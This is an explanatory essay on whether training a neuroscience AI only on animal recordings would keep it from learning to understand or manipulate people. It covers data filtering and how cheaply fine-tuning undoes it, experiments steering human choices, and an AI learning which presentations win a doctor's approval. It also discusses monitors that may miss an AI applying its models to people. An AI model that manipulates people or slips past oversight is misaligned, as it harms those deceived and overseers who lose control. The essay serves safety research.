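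If several tests are labeled "anxiety-like", a model that has never seen English can learn that people group them together, just as it could if the label were "measure 7". The animals' behavior doesn't always support the grouping. In *Experimenters’ sex modulates mouse behaviors and neural responses to ketamine*, Georgiou and colleagues (2022) found that mice took longer to start eating in a standard anxiety test when a man ran it than when a woman did. The experimenter's sex made no difference in another anxiety test, which measures how much mice prefer dark places to light ones. So the shared label may reveal more about how people think of anxiety than about what the tests have in common for a mouse.

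### The people in the room

In 2014, researchers at McGill University found that rodents reacted less to pain when a man was nearby. Scientific American's *Male researchers stress out rodents* explains that the animals' stress hormones rose and temporarily suppressed the pain response. Male guinea pigs, rats, cats and dogs had the same effect, and the only exception was the rodents' own male cage mates. The rodents were apparently reacting to the smell of an unfamiliar male mammal, so their behavior reveals almost nothing specific to people.

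The experimenter's sex can also determine whether a drug seems to work. Georgiou and colleagues gave mice ketamine, a fast-acting antidepressant, before the swim test. The mice floated less only if a man had injected the drug. This held for all five pairs of experimenters, and again at Yale University, where eight men and eight women gave the injections. When experimenters wore gowns and gloves and worked in a cabinet that kept their scent away from the mice, ketamine had no effect, whether a man or a woman injected it. The drug did work when a woman used the cabinet with T-shirts men had worn placed inside.

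The men's scent activated neurons that release the stress hormone CRF, and ketamine's effect on the mice seemed to depend on this. But an older antidepressant worked whether a man or a woman injected it, and so did ketamine in one strain of mouse. In six mice, the activity of these CRF neurons differed depending on whether the mouse was investigating a swab from a man, from a woman or with only water. An AI might therefore be able to infer from brain recordings alone that a man had been in the room.

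Animal data also carry traces of how experimenters use their hands. Burdge and colleagues asked two experienced researchers to press a thin filament against a force sensor for two seconds at a time. The length of the presses varied by about 12% for each researcher but by 61% when their results were combined. A robot's presses didn't vary in length at all. Mice pulled their paws away more often when tested by the researcher who pressed longer.

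Even when a robot touched the mice, the person in the room affected their responses. In a test with three men and three women, female mice were more sensitive than male mice when a man was present, but there was no clear difference with a woman or with nobody. Individual researchers may also affect the mice regardless of sex, and Burdge and colleagues suggest that the researchers' anxiety, hygiene or pets could be the reason. If anxiety is part of it, the recordings contain a little information about the researcher's mood, but the experiment didn't test this.

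Researchers disagree about how large these effects usually are. *Automated Home-Cage Testing as a Tool to Improve Reproducibility of Behavioral Research?* describes an analysis of a large archive of pain tests in which the experimenter affected the results more than the mouse's genes did. But in *Role of Environment and Experimenter in Reproducibility of Behavioral Studies*, the experimenter and the laboratory each accounted for only about 5% to 10% of the variation, while the strain of mouse accounted for 70%. The two analyses covered different kinds of behavior, and a person who applies a painful stimulus by hand probably has more influence than one who puts a mouse in a maze and films it.

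### The horse that could count

In 1904, a German horse named Clever Hans seemed able to read and do arithmetic, tapping out his answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst tested him with large blinders. Hans got 89% of the answers right when he could see the questioner, but only two out of 35 when he couldn't.

Pfungst's *Clever Hans* explains how the horse tapped out correct answers. After asking a question, people leaned slightly forward, and Hans started tapping. When he reached the right number, they jerked their heads slightly upward, and he stopped. They didn't know they were doing this, and even people who watched Pfungst closely missed the movements unless they knew what to look for. Pfungst could get correct answers without asking the question.

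The horse Clever Hans learned that people tend to move their heads when a number they are waiting for arrives, though he may have learned this only as a signal to stop tapping. A record of his performance would contain much more than he knew. If someone trained an AI on the questions and the number of taps, the AI could learn arithmetic even though Hans couldn't add, because the answers came from the people. It couldn't learn arithmetic from the tap counts alone.

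This kind of cue still gets into research. Beran (2012), in *Did You Ever Hear the One About the Horse that Could Count?*, complains that too many papers pass peer review without proper controls, including studies in which one experimenter presents the choices, watches the animal respond and records the result. Handlers can also cue dogs that search for drugs or other targets. *Methodological Considerations in Canine Olfactory Detection Research* reports that handlers may walk faster past places they think are empty and linger where they expect a target, and that their expectations can affect accuracy. Data on where the dogs signaled a find therefore partly reflect what their handlers believed.

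That is closer to knowledge of a human mind than the smell of a T-shirt, but it covers only beliefs about where something is. Automated tasks give animals less opportunity to pick up such beliefs from people. In the wheel experiment, the mouse got its information from a screen and its water from a spout, so there was no questioner whose cues it could follow.

### What developers could remove

Developers could leave out the papers, replace the labels with codes, and delete the names of researchers and laboratories. The data would still include times, positions, spikes, drops of water, the structure of the tasks, and the animals' reactions to the people around them. The dates would probably show that the experimenters did not work most weekends. Developers could delete the dates and times too, but that would remove information relevant to the animals, since season and time of day also affected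 pain sensitivity in the archive of mouse tests.

Laboratories can prevent some experimenter effects before recording anything. Burdge and colleagues' robot keeps people out of the room. *Generalizability of 3-day refined handling across mouse strains* (2026) reports that a few days of gentle handling benefited mice and suggests that the handler's sex made little difference. McGill University, in announcing the 2014 findings, proposed that male experimenters wait in the room before testing, because their effect fades. But in *Sex-specific stress and biobehavioral responses to human experimenters in rats*, the effect did not fade, and smell alone couldn't explain it.

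Deleting information about the experimenters would make the data less useful for research. The McGill team wanted papers to state the experimenter's gender, which few did. Suppose ketamine reduces floating by 60 seconds when men inject it and not at all when women do. If men and women each gave half the injections in a dataset, the average reduction would be 30 seconds, which is wrong for both groups. If the dataset didn't record who gave the injections, an AI analyzing it would find that the drug worked in some experiments and failed in others, and might never identify the reason. Replacing "man" and "woman" with "A" and "B" would solve the statistical problem, but a scientist would need to know what the letters meant to fix the experiment.

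Replacing the other labels with codes would make little difference to a neuroscientist who only wanted to predict one measurement from another. But if she wanted to know whether a compound might help anxious patients, she would have to decide for herself that "measure 7" was relevant and work out what a change in it would mean for a person. Percie du Sert and colleagues stress that without a full account of the methods, nobody can judge how reliable a finding is or repeat the experiment. An AI without the papers would lack most of that account, and it couldn't warn her that drugs that block CRF had already failed in patients.

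## Does leaving out human data keep a neuroscience AI from understanding people?

Developers could leave out human data in very different ways. They might train a narrow model on raw animal recordings alone, or on those recordings plus papers about animals. They might start with a general language model, which has already read about people, and fine-tune it on animal data. Or they might train a narrow model and leave out data on mammals and social behavior too. The table gives a rough judgment of how much each model would know about someone like the woman at dinner.

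| Training data | Predicting behavior | Mechanisms | What changes behavior | Learned content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw animal recordings | Roughly, in simple tasks | A good deal | Some | Almost none |
| Raw recordings and papers about animals | Somewhat better | More, including known differences between species | More, including some results from patients | Some, mostly about illness and research |
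| General human writing, then animal data | Well | A good deal | A great deal | A great deal |
| Raw recordings without mammals or social behavior | Poorly | Only the most widespread | A little | Almost none |

### What each model would learn

A model trained on raw recordings would learn mainly about mechanisms. Much of what it learned would also be true of people, because people and mice share most of their types of brain cell and the amygdala seems to speed up learning about threats in both. The model would be worse at predicting human behavior, because the same equations can describe both species with different parameter values, as they did in the flash-counting game. It might also learn that unpredictable rewards keep an animal working, but it would not learn what a boss is.

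Apart from tests on single cells, nobody seems to have measured how well a neuroscience model trained without human data performs on human data. In the closest experiment, *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) trained models to fill in hidden parts of protein sequences, with and without viral proteins in the data. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, they got better at predicting the effects of mutations. The models trained without viral proteins improved as much as the others on non-viral proteins, but only 36% as much on viral proteins (with a 95% range of 13% to 60%).

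So the models learned something about viruses from other organisms, but much less than they would have learned from viruses. The two largest models lost more accuracy in predicting how well a mutated virus functions than in predicting how stable its proteins are. Stability depends on chemistry that all proteins share, so it makes sense that predictions of it transferred better. An AI trained without human data might similarly lose less accuracy in predicting how a person's neurons fire than in predicting the person's everyday behavior. The loss also varied greatly between virus families and was close to zero for some, so an average result for human psychology could be a poor guide to any particular ability.

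Papers about animals often mention patients, so adding them would teach the model about patients too. Even occasional mentions can matter. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) notes that the language model GPT-2 picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in English documents. In the abstract about the robot that pricks mice, one of the nine sentences was about people. If that were typical, a million such abstracts would contain a million sentences about people, or about 20 million words. Most would be about symptoms, drugs and laboratory work, so the model would learn far more about depression than about whether it is rude to answer a message at the table.

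A general language model has already learned about people from its training text, and fine-tuning it on mouse data wouldn't remove that knowledge. Larger models also tend to understand people better. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that they do better on tests of inferring what characters in a story believe and what speakers imply.

*Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) argues that such results are misleading because a model's answers look human when a question resembles its training text, but can differ from people's after small changes to a moral scenario. The paper acknowledges that some of these failures are less frequent in larger models. Even if the criticism is right, it gives little reassurance about manipulation, because most people's worries about work, money and family are very common in the training text.

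Deleting words such as "know" and "believe" from a language model's training text would probably leave most of the information about how people think. "She went back to the restaurant for her keys" implies that she believes her keys are there, without using either word. To remove that kind of information, developers would have to remove nearly every story about people, and most news and history. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025) repeats an earlier suggestion to train models with and without such words and compare how well they reason about minds, which would still be a useful experiment.

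Removing mammals from the animal data would remove people's closest relatives. In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) studied how much relatives matter, using a DNA model whose developers had excluded viruses that infect complex organisms. They fine-tuned the model on some of the excluded viruses and tested it on others. When the fine-tuning data included other species from the same genus, the model needed at most 50 steps to predict the missing species' DNA as well as it predicted ordinary DNA. When a whole genus was missing, 1,000 steps reduced a standard measure of prediction error by only about 20% in one family of viruses, and 2,000 steps made no significant difference in another.

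If the same pattern holds for brain data, a model trained on flies and fish would give us much less knowledge of people than one trained on mice and monkeys. It could still learn widespread mechanisms such as learning from reward. But excluding mammals would mainly remove knowledge of mechanisms, which neuroscientists want from the model. It would remove very little learned content, because mouse recordings contain hardly any. The same is true of excluding social behavior, since experiments on rank in mice reveal almost nothing about prestige.

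### The argument for leaving people out

For a model trained on raw animal recordings, the safety argument has three steps:

1. Manipulating people requires learned content.
2. Raw animal recordings contain almost none.
3. So a model trained only on them has almost none and can't manipulate people.

The first step is right about elaborate deception, such as the fake message from the hospital, but some forms of influence require much less knowledge of people. A slot machine's reward schedule, which also works on pigeons, keeps people playing even if its designer knows nothing about their lives.

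The second step holds for raw recordings, apart from traces such as the smell of an experimenter. It fails once developers add papers.

The third step has two weaknesses. A model that starts out with no information about people may learn about them later, and a model can learn which of its actions influence people without learning why.

### Steering people's choices

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) tested how far a computer could steer people by using a model of how they choose. They first trained a small neural network to imitate people's choices in a simple game, then trained a second network, the adversary, to influence the first. New volunteers then played against the adversary.

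In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares, and a smiley or sad face told them whether they had won a cent. The adversary controlled when each square would pay, with the goal of making people choose one of them, the target, more often. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, so it couldn't simply reward the target more. The imitation network had learned from 484 people. When 157 others played against the adversary, they chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% we would expect without steering.

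The adversary had no information about these people except their choices in the game. In a second task, it didn't have people's choices either. People had to press a key for most shapes and hold back for a few, and the adversary controlled only the timing of the rare shapes. People made 11.7 mistakes on average when the adversary set the order, compared with 9.5 when the order was random.

In the third game, which involved trust, people could invest money with the adversary. The investment tripled, and the adversary chose how much to give back. One version of the adversary learned to keep as much as possible over ten rounds, and it earned significantly more than random play did. Another version, trained to make the two players' earnings equal, reduced the gap between them, so the same kind of knowledge can be used for quite different aims.

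These experiments count against the first step, because the adversary needed hardly any learned content. It didn't use language and had no information about who was playing. However, the imitation networks had learned from hundreds of people, so the experiments don't show what an AI with only animal data could do. Dezfouli and colleagues didn't test an adversary trained on animals' choices, and nobody else seems to have either.

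The researchers tried something similar with Q-learning, a standard computer method that learns from reward prediction errors, much like the models of dopamine in monkeys. They trained one adversary against Q-learning programs and another against the network that imitated people, then swapped their opponents. The table shows how often each opponent chose the square that the adversary preferred.

| Adversary trained against | Playing Q-learning programs | Playing simulated people | Playing real people |
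|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning programs | 73.4% | 58.1% | Not tested |
| Simulated people | 55.2% | 76.4% | 70% |

Against simulated people, the adversary trained on Q-learning raised the rate of the target choice to 58.1%, while the one trained on human choices raised it to 76.4%. Measured from 50%, a general theory of reward learning gave about 31% of the influence that human data did (8.1 versus 26.4 percentage points). That is enough to matter, but it comes from simulations, and Q-learning is only a rough stand-in for an animal. Real rats and monkeys have habits and biases that Q-learning leaves out. An adversary trained on animals might do better than 58.1% if people share those habits and biases, or worse if they don't.

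Someone could find out by training the imitation network on rats or monkeys playing the same game and then testing the adversary on human volunteers. This would be one of the most direct tests of the safety argument, though it would cover only choices worth about a cent, which are probably much easier to influence than a decision to hand over one's savings.

### Does a model stay ignorant?

Several groups have removed a subject from an AI's training data and then tried to teach the AI that subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of language models with 6.9 billion parameters. Their stricter filter discarded any document containing at least two terms from a blocklist, which removed 8.4% of the main training documents. The filtered models scored no better than chance on one kind of test of the subject,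 and their other abilities didn't noticeably suffer.

The filtered models' ignorance was fairly durable and resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) from the missing subject. Methods that suppress knowledge after training were much easier to undo. One of them quickly stopped working when O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the model on ordinary encyclopedia articles. This is another reason to doubt that fine-tuning a general language model on mouse data would make it ignorant of people.

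But the filtered models could use the missing information once someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions based on research abstracts, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract with a question. A different safeguard, which disrupts how a model processes the forbidden subject, kept models from using the abstracts this way. Still, no combination of defenses held up when a model was fine-tuned and then given the questions with the abstracts attached.

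Even if a language model had learned nothing about people, it might learn a lot about them from one patient's file. A model that accepts only neural spikes and wheel angles couldn't read the file, so it would be less likely to learn about people by accident.

Studies that removed medical text from training data give mixed evidence on how long the resulting gap in a model's knowledge lasts. Rathi and Radford compared removing individual medical words and phrases with removing whole documents. After words and phrases were removed, their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Removing whole documents had a much smaller effect, equivalent to training with one thirtieth of the computing power. Models trained on data filtered by either method scored near chance on two medical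 exams.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) found that a model could very quickly learn material left out of its training. They trained a model of about a billion parameters without the fifth of the training text that had the most medical content, then fine-tuned it on medical papers. After 100,000 tokens, or roughly 75,000 words, it predicted such papers as well as a model trained on all the text. When they also trained the model at intervals to get worse at medical text, reaching that level took about 2.1 million tokens, 20 times as many.

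This is far from the 300 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used, but they asked questions about facts, while Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the model predicted the next word. A model may get better at that partly by picking up the vocabulary and style of medical papers, without learning much medicine.

Fine-tuning on even 300 million tokens isn't much of an obstacle for someone who has the data. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that it costs about $50, and they restored the lost abilities of their largest protein model for at most about $80. In their experiments, larger models lost more from filtering and cost more to restore, but restoring them still cost very little compared with building them.

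Teaching a narrow neuroscience model about people would probably be harder than teaching the language models in these experiments the one subject they lacked. The language models already had English and a great deal of knowledge about the world, while a model trained on mouse recordings would lack nearly everything that people talk about. But the protein experiments suggest that a fairly small amount of human data might be enough to teach it how human neurons fire.

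### Learning from users

A model can also learn about people by working with them, even if nobody intends to teach it. Suppose an AI trained on mouse data recommends settings for a brain implant, and a doctor accepts or rejects each recommendation. The doctor accepts 60% of the recommendations the AI presents one way and 40% of equally good ones it presents another way.

After *n* tries of each, the difference between the two acceptance rates will be about 0.2 on average, with a standard deviation of

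√((0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6)/*n*)

With *n* = 20, the standard deviation is about 0.155. The true difference is 1.29 times as large, so the AI would correctly identify the more persuasive presentation about 90% of the time. It would need only 40 recommendations, and it wouldn't have to know why the presentation worked. An AI trained on animal data might need even fewer, since animal data can be as informative as data from a few people.

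Whether this happens depends on what developers reward. If they reward the AI when the doctor approves, it will tend to learn how to get approval. This is the same problem as with the transit network in Kumar and Garrabrant's argument, and it doesn't require any human data at the start. If a program scores the AI only by comparing its predictions with recorded spikes, the AI has no opportunity to learn what persuades doctors.

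Learning what persuades a doctor is also much easier than learning the doctor's language. The doctor's acceptances and rejections, however many there were, would not teach the AI about the doctor's sister or her operation unless they came with words or records. An AI far more capable than people, with its own goals and access to the outside world, would have a reason to look for such information and might learn it quickly. Leaving out human data therefore offers more protection with a narrow model that only analyzes recordings than with a powerful system that acts in the world.

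### Giving up human oversight

People can check an AI's results and the reasoning behind them. In neuroscience, a program can often check the results by comparing predictions with recordings, which gives the AI little information about people. To check the reasoning, people usually examine the AI's steps and tell it which ones make sense. Their feedback can show the AI what they find convincing and what they overlook. A developer who wants to keep the AI ignorant of people may therefore have to give up much of this oversight.

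The objection is that this could make the AI more dangerous, because developers who reward only results may get an AI that reasons in ways nobody understands. For example, an AI could learn to predict a mouse's choices from faint electrical noise made by the water valve, and its predictions would be excellent as long as the valve was there. A scientist who followed its reasoning might notice the problem, but a program that only compared predictions with choices would not. In a more powerful system, a hidden flaw like this could be an unwanted goal.

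Critics of the restriction also doubt that it is a realistic path to safe AI. Teaching a machine to reason seems much easier if it learns from people than if it has to discover everything through trial and error. These critics would rather improve oversight and encourage developers to use AI more for physics and engineering than for sales and marketing.

Supporters reply that overseeing an AI and keeping it ignorant of people carry different risks, and that both are worth working on while nobody knows how to make either safe. They are also less confident that oversight will work, and they think an inspector could more easily confirm that an AI isn't thinking about people at all than that its thoughts about them are honest.

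Some evidence suggests that this kind of inspection could work. Rathi and Radford found that a simple test of a model's internal activity could tell medical text from other text, even when the model had been trained without medical text. The test was only slightly less accurate than on an ordinary model, and the difference shrank as models grew. When they trained their models to refuse medical questions, the one with medical words removed from its training refused about twice as often as an unfiltered model. But the filtered models had trouble telling text on neurology from text on infectious disease. So an AI that is ignorant of people might learn to refuse every question about them, but not learn to refuse a swindler's questions while still answering a doctor's.

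Monitoring an AI for thoughts about people is harder when the AI works on neuroscience. Thoughts about protein folding are quite different from thoughts about people, but a model of how a mouse learns fear may also be a good model of how a person does. A monitor that blocked the AI from using such a model would keep it from doing its work, while one that allowed it might not detect when the AI began applying the model to a person.

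Developers could try to keep some oversight while revealing less to the AI by asking reviewers to follow fixed rules, such as rejecting any prediction that depends on a recording made after the event. The AI would then learn the rules and relatively little about the reviewers. But fixed rules can cover only the mistakes that someone anticipated, and a scientist's judgment is most useful for catching the rest.

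### The cost to neuroscience and medicine

An AI without human data could still be very useful in a mouse laboratory. It could sort spikes, find patterns in thousands of recordings and suggest the next experiment. It would be much less useful for patients, because it couldn't check which mechanisms differ in people. Every decoder that carried over from monkeys to paralyzed patients needed human recordings before it worked.

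The filtering experiments suggest what else might be lost. When Rathi and Radford asked their filtered models common health questions, the answers scored about a tenth as high for correctness as an unfiltered model's. One answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria". In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, removing medical documents damaged knowledge of biology about a third as much as knowledge of medicine. Human and animal neuroscience overlap at least as much as medicine and biology do, so a filter strict enough to remove one could easily damage the other.

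Scientists could have the AI study mice and propose a mechanism, then check it against patient data themselves. This would keep the human data away from the AI, but it would also leave scientists with much of the slow work that the AI was supposed to do.

Developers and users could also control who can add the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give a filtered model access to sensitive databases only when it is working for trusted users. A hospital could give a model the same kind of restricted access to patient records, or fine-tune its own copy of a model trained on animal data on patients' brain recordings. Copies in mouse laboratories would still lack the human data. This works only while the company or hospital controls the model, since anyone who obtained a copy could fine-tune it on any data they chose.

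Developers may also be able to recover some of the medical value of human data without adding much risk, because the safety argument is mainly about what an AI learns, not which species the data come from. A few hours of recordings from a patient who imagines drawing straight lines could make a decoder work, and would probably teach an AI less about how to deceive people than a collection of papers about mice would.
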